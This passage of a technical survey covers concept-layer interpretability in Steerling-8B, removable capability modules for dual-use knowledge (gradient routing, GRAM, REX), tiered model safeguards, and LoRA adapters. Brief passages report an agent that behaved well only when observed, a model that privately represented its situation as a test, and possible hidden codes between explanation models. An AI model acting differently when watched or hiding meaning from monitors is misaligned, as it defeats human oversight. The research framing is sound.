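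"Goal" is still fairly likely because the unknown concept and the residual add 1.15 to its score. If either carries information about football, suppressing the named concept does not remove football's influence on the prediction.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure how a concept layer affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without one, using both the diffusion design and the usual next-token design. At each of four compute budgets, they compared several model sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss. This loss falls with compute $C$ roughly as a power law, $\mathcal{L}^* = a\,C^{\alpha}$. For next-token models, the exponent $\alpha$ was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset to the loss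 instead of a growing penalty.

The offset is in the exponent, however, so its effect on loss changes with compute. Taken literally, the fits imply that next-token models with concepts would improve by about 5% relative to those without for every hundredfold increase in compute. Madsen and colleagues don't expect this advantage to last. They attribute it to their smallest models, in which the concept layer makes up as much as 89% of the parameters and holds back performance. In Steerling-8B, it makes up about 4%.

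The paper describes its experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which is about 50-fold. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$. The results show no sign that the penalty for using concepts grows with compute, but the range is too short to rule out a growing penalty in much larger models.

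Training Steerling-8B took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 that the researchers predicted from the small models. They also compared it with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, about 10% below the average of six such models from 2023 to early 2025. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was larger after instruction tuning, when the model averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 26% below its peers.

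These comparisons cannot isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in data and training. Some of Steerling-8B's weakness comes from how it was trained. Madsen and colleagues used little math and code at first and masked too much of the text late in training, which lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam by about a quarter from its peak. A later training stage raised that score from 29.8% to 46.4%. Even so, a concept layer requires far less computation than the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, which need at least 100 times as much as comparable dense models.

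### How much passes through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a token's score comes from concepts rather than from the residual:

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

For "goal" in the worked example, this share is 2.85/3.25, or 88%. Steerling-8B averaged 87.6% before instruction tuning and 89.3% after it. But the measure counts known and unknown concepts together. In the example, the named concepts supply only 65% of the score. If they supplied 3% and the unknown concept 85%, the result would still be 88%. The Steerling-8B figures are therefore upper limits on the share from named concepts, which could be much lower.

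The measure also ignores the direction of each contribution. If the known concepts added 3 to a score, the unknown ones subtracted 3 and the residual added 0.5, the measure would be 92%, even though the entire net score would come from the residual.

People can try to label the unknown concepts after training. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; updated March 2026), an essay by Guide Labs' chief executive, reports finding one for British spelling, one for broken Unicode and one for "you" in six languages. Such labeling is post-hoc interpretation, much like labeling the features of a sparse autoencoder, and three quarters of the model's concepts depend on it for their labels.

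When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, all of the output had to pass through concepts, but accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell from about 36% to 31%. They kept the residual in Steerling-8B. Instruction tuning weakened the separation between known and unknown concepts. The independence loss, which increases with their overlap, rose from 1.5 to 2.9, so more of a suppressed concept may survive in the unknown part of the chat version.

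### Whether the labels fit

To test the Atlas labels, Madsen and colleagues took 100 concepts and listed the words that are unusually common in text with each label. Nine people saw only these lists, named each concept and rated how well the words fit together. They found a clear concept in 55% of cases and mostly noise in 17%.

Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the lists without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that a language model can name such groups of words at least as well as people. It isn't evidence about Steerling-8B, because the word lists came from the labeled text and not from that model's units.

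Madsen and colleagues checked which tokens each concept's vector makes most likely. An AI judge then scored how well these tokens matched the concept's label. Before instruction tuning, the average score was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a good match with some noise. Many labels could still be poor with this average. The judge was the same language model that had written the tags and named the concepts, so it may repeat the mistakes it made there.

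Another measure, the concept loss, was 0.002 after every stage of training. A low loss is easy to reach because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If eight apply, about the average in Atlas's test sample, a model that always gave every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002.

One experiment suggests that leakage is a real danger. For much of pretraining, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's concept activations with the Atlas labels half the time, to reduce the chance that training on the language-modeling loss would repurpose those activations. When they phased out this replacement in a smaller model, its language performance stayed the same, but the match between labels and tokens stalled at 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. The match held up when they phased out the replacement later in Steerling-8B's training, so the timing seems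 to matter.

### Steering and its side effects

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, an operator adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers. This can change the model's output without a new prompt or retraining. The effect is harder to predict than in the worked example, because the layers after the first addition process the vector in non-linear ways.

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts. An AI judge scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read:

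| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

In the pretrained model, about a third of the less common concepts did not become active at any strength. The researchers therefore added short training phases in which they injected concept vectors and trained the model to respond. Steering improved, but the steered text still read worse than text from an ordinary prompt, which expressed the concept somewhat less strongly.

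Subtracting a concept's vector to suppress it lowers the scores of the tokens the concept promotes, but also raises the scores of tokens it opposes. Suppressing the concept "academic and commercial publishing" this way made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Madsen and colleagues corrected this by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept promotes. But the correction ignores context, so if the concept promotes "paper", the word also becomes less likely in a text about wallpaper.

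Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 labeled examples. That is substantial for a method that requires no retraining, but almost three in ten outputs were still harmful. These percentages don't measure the effect on harmless requests, where words shared between topics would matter most.

Adebayo also writes that users can trace which training documents "drove" an output. But the system retrieves training text that resembles the output, and Madsen and colleagues state in the technical paper that this shows similarity, not causation. Deleting the retrieved documents and retraining might not change the output.

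### The distance to the most capable models

Steerling-8B is small by current standards, as Kimi K3 has about 350 times as many parameters. Its training also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the concepts would keep their meanings under reinforcement learning, which could repurpose a concept if that earned more reward. As future work, Madsen and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for the concepts it uses and breaking down an agent's decisions into concepts while it works.

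The researchers expect the concept layer to take up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models if the concept library stays the same size, but they also hope to expand it to millions of concepts. Each known concept in Steerling-8B needs two sets of 4,096 weights, one to detect it and one for its vector, so a million known concepts would add 8.2 billion weights and roughly double the model's size. Compressing the vectors, as the researchers did for the unknown concepts, would reduce the number of added weights. But a larger library also needs more labels, and rare concepts are the hardest to label well.

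### Built-in or post-hoc interpretability

The case for building interpretability into a model rests largely on the failures of methods that explain it after training. Adebayo describes a test of fifteen methods for showing which parts of an image a network relied on. The methods still produced plausible pictures when the experimenters gave the network's last layer random weights. Adebayo also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which partly random sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on several tests of interpretability.

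Madsen and colleagues add that equally accurate models can work differently inside, so even a correct explanation of one may not apply to another. Fixing the concept library before training gives every model the same vocabulary of known concepts, but the unknown concepts can still differ between training runs.

Another limitation is that Steerling-8B's concept layer sits above 32 transformer layers, and the concepts describe only the output of the last one. If the model reaches an answer in several steps, the earlier steps may never appear as concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not make every neuron understandable.

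Some post-hoc tools do examine those earlier steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts at each layer by applying a linear map to the hidden state. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

Researchers at the large companies have meanwhile lowered their ambitions for post-hoc interpretability. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team no longer focuses mainly on fully explaining how models work and now favors research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

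Lindsey gives practical reasons for translating a model's internal activity into text. Investigators need to know why a model misbehaved, and written reasoning may reveal less as newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Translation also looks more feasible than a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though not as its main safeguard.

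*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One copy turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

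Such checks are necessary because the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. For example, the two copies could come to use particular phrases as a code that human readers would misunderstand. This would be the same problem as leakage in a concept layer, where the model passes on information that the readable label doesn't describe.

The retreat from full explanation supports Adebayo's view that finished models are very hard to take apart, but it doesn't show that companies should switch to concept layers. Post-hoc tools work on the models people already use, whereas a concept layer like Steerling-8B's requires training a new model. The new model also loses some ability, and nobody can yet estimate how much at the largest scale. Researchers could also combine the two approaches by applying post-hoc tools to the 32 layers below Steerling-8B's concepts.

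A direct comparison would be more informative than either side's general arguments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents that could read the written descriptions did better than those with other tools. Researchers could train the same fault into a model with a concept layer and check whether the concepts reveal the fault. The library has only eight labels for alignment, so the evidence might well appear among the unknown concepts, which someone would have to interpret after training.

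## Capabilities placed in removable modules

When an operator suppresses a named concept in Steerling-8B, related knowledge can remain in the unknown concepts and the residual. To remove a capability more fully, developers can use one of several training methods that confine what a model learns from chosen data to a known set of weights, which they can later switch off or delete. FlexOlmo's opt-out uses the same principle to separate data by owner.

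Researchers developed these methods mainly for dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. For example, designing a vaccine requires much of the same virology as making a virus more dangerous. With removable modules, a single model could have different capabilities switched on for each user.

Data filtering is the most dependable way to produce several profiles. The developer trains a separate model from scratch for each profile, leaving out the text that model shouldn't learn from. Training one model to refuse certain requests takes much less compute but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights. Unlearning methods adjust a finished model's weights to suppress that knowledge, but further training often brings it back.

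### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, the gradient from each example can change every weight in the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. The example changes no weights where the mask is 0, and training proceeds as usual where it is 1. The mask affects only learning, so the whole network still takes part in the prediction.

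Developers who can label all the virology texts could filter them out, so gradient routing is more useful when some labels are missing. Suppose a prediction is the sum of a core weight $a$ and a module weight $b$, both starting at 0, and the right answer on virology text is 1. Training on labeled virology text updates only $b$, which rises to 1. When unlabeled virology text arrives, $a + b$ is already correct, so $a$ stays at 0, and deleting $b$ returns the prediction to 0. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. If $b$ had reached only 0.5 before the unlabeled text arrived, the two weights would split the remaining error equally and $a$ would end at 0.25.

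They found signs of it in a model with 303 million parameters. They routed the token "California" to one number in the hidden state. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, they routed stories about forests to extra neurons and then deleted the neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, this removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering the training data did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

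The method was imprecise in a test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small block of neurons. Deleting the block damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.7 on virology text and by 1.9 on ordinary web text. After some further training on both kinds of text, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text.

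Gradient routing can also separate behaviors. In a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to walk to diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the reward distinguished between them only in episodes that were observed. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to avoid ghosts when it was observed and to seek nearby ones when it wasn't. Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to train a diamond expert and a ghost expert, then kept only the diamond expert. With 5% of episodes observed, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation.

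### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and named their version Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the target domain. Labels then determine which weights run and which ones learn:

| Training text | Weights that run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as target domain | All | Reserved weights only |
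| Labeled as other text | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The second row accustoms the rest of the model to working alone, so deleting the reserved weights does less damage.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish text, whereas a model trained on filtered data learns from all the text that the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Gradient measurements also supported absorption, since unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved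 weights.

A second experiment used the labels of a real classifier. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Many articles with other labels, such as medicine, also contain some biology. At any given level of general ability, the new method removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles alone, and more than a stricter filter that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It made general learning about 5% to 6% less efficient. The removal withstood further training about as well as the stricter filtering did, and undoing it took seven times as much training as undoing removal by a standard unlearning method.

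These models are far too small to have dangerous abilities. Biology made up almost 4% of the training text, probably a much larger share than hazardous material makes up in practice.

### How GRAM divides the network

Selective Gradient Masking produces two versions of a model, with and without one domain. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several domains at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), starts from a dense transformer. Each layer has a large core feed-forward network and one small auxiliary module per restricted domain. The layer's output is

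$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the auxiliary modules, and each switch $m_i$ is 0 or 1. The core is always on. GRAM has no learned router, because the label of the training text sets the switches during training and the user's profile sets them afterwards.

Training processes text in batches, and each batch comes from one domain:

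- On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module run. The module always learns. The core, together with the attention layers and everything else the domains share, learns only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, the auxiliary spread.
- On a batch of general text, the core runs and learns. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, the core robustness, one randomly chosen auxiliary module also runs and learns.

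A third setting, the auxiliary factor, determines how often the restricted domains come up.

In models trained on stories, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved performance on both general and permitted topics because the core learned from more text. But some of what the core learned concerned the restricted topics, so more knowledge of them remained when a module was off.

Core robustness has a different trade-off. At 0, the core never trains on general text with a module running, so switching a module on makes the model worse at general text. At 1, the core always trains with a module running and comes to depend on it, so the model gets worse when all modules are off. Roland and colleagues recommend 0.3 to 0.5 for the spread and 0.2 to 0.5 for core robustness.

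### The compute ratio

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, because the same difference can take little training to achieve early on and a great deal later. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into amounts of training. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss on each domain after $s$ training steps. The compute ratio of another model is

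$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the baseline})}$$

where $L^{-1}$ gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as good as the finished baseline on that domain.

Suppose the baseline's virology loss after $s$ steps is $L(s) = 6\,s^{-0.1}$, and it trains for 10,000 steps, reaching a loss of 2.39. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.50. The baseline reached that loss after $(6/2.50)^{10} \approx 6{,}340$ steps, so the compute ratio is 0.63. The GRAM model gives the correct token about a tenth less probability on average than the fully trained baseline, but the baseline needed more than a third of its training to reduce its loss from 2.50 to 2.39.

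A removed capability never scores near 0 on this scale. Virology papers, for example, are largely ordinary English, which a model learns to predict from other text. The fair baseline is therefore a model trained on data filtered to exclude the domain.

### Results with stories

The first models had 26 million parameters and learned from two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, each had a module. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separately filtered models and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method:

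| Compute ratio | GRAM | Filtered models | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Retained topics | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Removed topics | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Removed topics after further training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched the filtered models on all four measures, while further training almost completely undid the unlearning. DEMix, whose experts have no shared core, scored only 0.25 on general topics because each expert had to learn basic English from its own small part of the text.

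Samples of the models' writing show the effect more directly. One story begins with a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module on, he meets a small glowing alien. When the module is off, the story still makes sense, but he finds tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The separation also held with more modules, covering 20 restricted topics instead of four. Retained topics stayed at about 0.9 and removed topics stayed at or below 0.74, though general topics were somewhat lower at 0.88.

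### Results with dual-use subjects

The next models had 800 million parameters and were trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. A further 1% of text covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens on each. Lisp represented specialized code, such as a company's private codebase. Each domain's module had 49 million parameters.

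GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general, retained and removed domains. Turning off the virology module raised the loss on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", but hardly at all on ordinary words. Operators can also switch a module partly on. As the virology module's weight increased from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, and general performance stayed the same.

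Much of this doesn't require GRAM. Adapters trained on top of a finished core model did about as well when each was used alone. GRAM did better when several domains were on together, because the adapters then interfered with one another. It also worked better when labels were missing. In models with 400 million parameters and labels for half the data, the removed domains scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

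They also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In both filtered and GRAM models, the compute ratio on removed domains fell with size, while general performance stayed close to the baseline. This is probably because small models learn mostly general language, which transfers to every domain, while larger models learn more that is specific to each domain. Removal also held up better under further training in larger models, but models of every size received the same amount of further training, which was a smaller share of the larger models' original training data.

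The evidence at the largest sizes is limited to one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM kept more virology than intended when that module was on. The researchers blame a change in how they combined gradients from different batches, and they expect better settings to fix this.

### The saving in training cost

GRAM needs a fifth of the training compute of filtering in these experiments because filtering requires five models, one without any restricted domain and one for each of the four domains. A developer who wanted only the model without any restricted domain would save no compute by using GRAM. But four modules can be turned on or off in $2^4 = 16$ combinations, each of which would need its own training run with filtering. In the 800-million-parameter model, the four modules add about 197 million parameters, though only the modules in the user's profile run.

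GRAM still has to be part of training from the start. Roland and colleagues note that the method would complicate training at a large company. They also don't know whether the separation lasts through the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### Moving knowledge into new experts

Most developers already have a trained model, in which hazardous knowledge is spread through the weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method meant to gather this knowledge into new experts added to an existing mixture-of-experts model.

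REX finds the experts that the router selects much more often for hazardous text than for general text. It adds copies of eight of them to every layer and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text runs without the new experts and updates only the old ones. Two penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light unlearning step to the rest of the model.

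For later fine-tuning, the developer puts the new experts back so that they absorb any hazardous knowledge the model picks up, then removes them again before release. Authorized users get the version with these experts.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open-weight models. They used a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%:

| Accuracy on hazardous biology | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
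|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX, new experts attached | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| REX, new experts removed | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Experts removed, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Standard unlearning (RMU), then fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

The new experts contain hazardous knowledge, since attaching them to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raises its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But they don't contain all of it, because removing them before the unlearning step lowered the score only to 62.9%. Relocation therefore isolates the knowledge less completely than separating it during the original training, and unlearning is needed to remove the rest.

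The best result after fine-tuning, in the fourth row, applies to the developer's own training with the new experts attached. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The fifth row is closer to that situation, and there about half or more of the removed accuracy returned, which is still better than unlearning alone. Removal held up better on a cybersecurity test, with scores of 27% to 34% after fine-tuning with the experts attached.

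### Knowledge with good and harmful uses

REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on the general exam MMLU from 82.4% to 77.2%. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the exam's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop across the three models. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on these subjects after the unlearning step alone, but 68.2% after REX.

Better training methods can reduce this problem but probably can't eliminate it. If a harmful task and a useful one require the same fact, that fact has to go either in the core, where everyone can use it, or in a module, where only some people can. Cloud and colleagues claim only that gradient routing may allow a better compromise than removing whole subjects.

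Capabilities can also arise from combinations of modules. A profile grants domains one at a time, but a dangerous task may need two domains that are each harmless alone, or a restricted fact that the user supplies in the prompt. Roland and colleagues checked that each domain keeps its performance when all modules are on, but they measured how well the model predicts text from single domains, not what it can do with several together. An operator would have to test the profiles people actually receive, and 20 modules allow more than a million possible profiles.

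Switching a module off also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model lacks the capability. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) makes this distinction. It adds private experts for using software tools to a frozen model. Before the router acts, a trusted record of the user's permissions determines whether those experts can run, so claiming to be an administrator in the prompt has no effect. In 96 cases where the system should have denied access, no private expert ran.

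The experts helped much more on some tests than on others. With them, success rose from 51% to 72% on one test of tool use and from 56% to 61% on a second. On a third, success was 15.0% without them and 14.4% with them, so denying access to the experts withheld nothing useful on that test.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic already offers one model in two versions with different permissions, but it separates them by safeguards rather than removable modules. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both versions use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organizations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

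Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that when the arrangement began in June, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests to Fable 5 that touched on certain topics. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those requests were harmless.

Such safeguards are easy to adjust. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. With GRAM, by contrast, moving a topic out of a restricted module would require further training.

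Safeguards also affect harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) discusses Anthropic's benchmark table for version 5.1, which shows a loss of 5.1 points on the programming test Terminal-Bench. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

The more important difference is that Fable keeps the restricted knowledge in its weights, so its safety depends on recognizing every dangerous request. A GRAM model with its virology module off doesn't need to detect dangerous virology questions, and a developer could publish its weights without that module. But turning the module off worsens the model's answers to a vaccine researcher's questions as well as to dangerous ones. A company could use both methods, with modules for the most hazardous subjects and safeguards for the rest.

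### Who sets the permissions

In all these designs, whoever runs the model decides which capabilities each user gets, but governments can also restrict access. US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until July 1, when both returned with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique that prompted the controls in over 99% of cases.

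The methods work regardless of the reason for a restriction. A company could place tax law in a module and charge extra for it, or a government could have a politically sensitive subject removed. Users can see a refusal, but they may not be able to tell whether a module is missing or the model is weak on the subject. Deciding who gets access also requires judging who deserves trust, which no training method can do. Anthropic's verification programs are for organizations, so a qualified researcher who works alone may have no way to apply.

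## Adapters and merged weights

GRAM's modules have to be part of a model from the start of training, so only the model's developer can create them. Most customers start from a finished model. They can fine-tune all its weights, which produces a second full-size model, or leave it unchanged and train a small adapter. They can also combine several fine-tuned versions by doing arithmetic on their weights.

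### Low-rank adaptation

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is much simpler than the matrix itself. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix $W$ and writes the change as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

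The rank $r$ is a small number chosen in advance. For an input $x$, the layer computes $Wx + B(Ax)$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns these into an update the same length as $Wx$. At rank 1, $A$ is a single pattern, and the layer adds the vector $B$ in proportion to how strongly the input matches that pattern.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% as many. Training starts with $B$ set to zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

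Hu and colleagues made 35-megabyte adapters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and takes up 350 gigabytes. Storing a hundred customized versions therefore required 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public adapters for seven widely used models and found a median rank of 16. Three quarters of the adapters modify all seven weight matrices in a transformer layer.

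### One base model, many adapters

An operator who needs only one adapter can compute $W + BA$ once and store the result, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. To switch tasks, the operator subtracts $BA$ and adds another adapter's product. But the merged weights can serve only one adapter at a time, which is inefficient if a clinic, a law firm and a school, each with its own adapter, send requests at once.

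*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the adapters separate. Its server multiplies all the waiting requests by $W$ in one operation, then adds to each the $BAx$ from its own adapter. With the matrix above, the second step adds only 0.8% to the number of multiplications. The server stores all adapters in main memory and copies those it needs to the graphics processor, so a single processor can serve thousands of them. Adapters for large models can still take up a lot of storage. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives the example of 500 adapters of 2 gigabytes each, which take up a terabyte.

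A server usually has to process a document separately for each adapter. It saves intermediate results for each token, but results computed with one adapter are generally wrong for another.

It is less clear how well such servers handle real traffic. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems and found that the median main experiment used just 20 adapters. No public record of language-model requests shows which adapter each request used, so most researchers used synthetic traffic. Reported speedups over the popular server software vLLM range from a few percent to 57.9-fold, but "vLLM" referred to at least five different setups.

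### When adapters match full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters learned small and medium-sized datasets as well as full fine-tuning did, with about two thirds of the computation. Training an $N \times N$ matrix normally takes three steps of $N^2$ multiplications each: computing the output, passing the error back to the input, and computing the gradient for the weights. LoRA skips the third step for the frozen matrix and adds $6Nr$ multiplications for its two smaller matrices. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the total is 67% of the computation for full fine-tuning.

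Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward networks, even with the same number of parameters. An adapter also has to be large enough for its data. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorizing text takes roughly 1 bit per token. A rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million parameters, enough by this estimate to memorize 88 million tokens. Learning general patterns takes less capacity than memorizing, so the adapter can probably learn from more tokens than that.

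The larger training runs in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used about 20 billion tokens. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell behind full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap on the much smaller instruction data, but not on the 20 billion tokens.

Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity, because each attempt at a problem may yield only one bit of information, whether the answer was right or wrong. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for the same Llama model, with 3 million parameters, did as well as full fine-tuning.

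*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) later compared adapters with full fine-tuning on nine models and four datasets from real customers, with 5,000 training examples each. Full fine-tuning was at least as good in all 72 comparisons, but adapters achieved a median of 98% of its improvement. Raising the adapters' rank improved results up to a rank of about 64.

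The gap can be larger when the training data mixes several subjects or a model learns one task after another. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) attributes part of this to adapters that use far fewer independent directions than their rank allows. A training penalty that spreads an adapter's changes over more directions improved results on mixed data at every tested rank of 16 or more.

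### Adding and subtracting task vectors

An adapter's product $BA$ is the difference between the customized weights and the original ones. The same difference exists for any fine-tuned model:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the model's weights. Ilharco and colleagues named these differences task vectors in 2022. They showed that adding several task vectors to one base model can combine skills, and subtracting one can weaken a behavior. For example, they fine-tuned a language model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which lowered the share of toxic outputs from about 5% to 1%.

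Task vectors interfere when they push the same weight in opposite directions. Take a model with two weights, (1.0, 1.0). Fine-tuning on law moves them to (1.8, 1.2), so the task vector is (0.8, 0.2). Fine-tuning on medicine moves them to (0.4, 1.4), so its task vector is (−0.6, 0.4). Suppose the error on each subject is the squared distance from the weights that its own fine-tuning found:

| Model | Weights | Error on law | Error on medicine |
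|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Both task vectors added | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Average of the task vectors added | (1.1, 1.3) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the stronger direction kept | (1.8, 1.3) | 0.01 | 1.97 |

Adding both edits makes the model worse at medicine than it was before any customization. Averaging them helps both subjects a little. The last row follows the main idea of TIES-Merging, which Prateek Yadav and colleagues proposed in 2023. For each weight, the method picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. Here the law edit sets the direction for the weight on which the edits conflict, and performance on medicine drops sharply. In a real network with billions of weights, each edit can set the direction for some of the conflicting weights. TIES-Merging also discards the smallest changes first,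 which reduces the number of conflicts.

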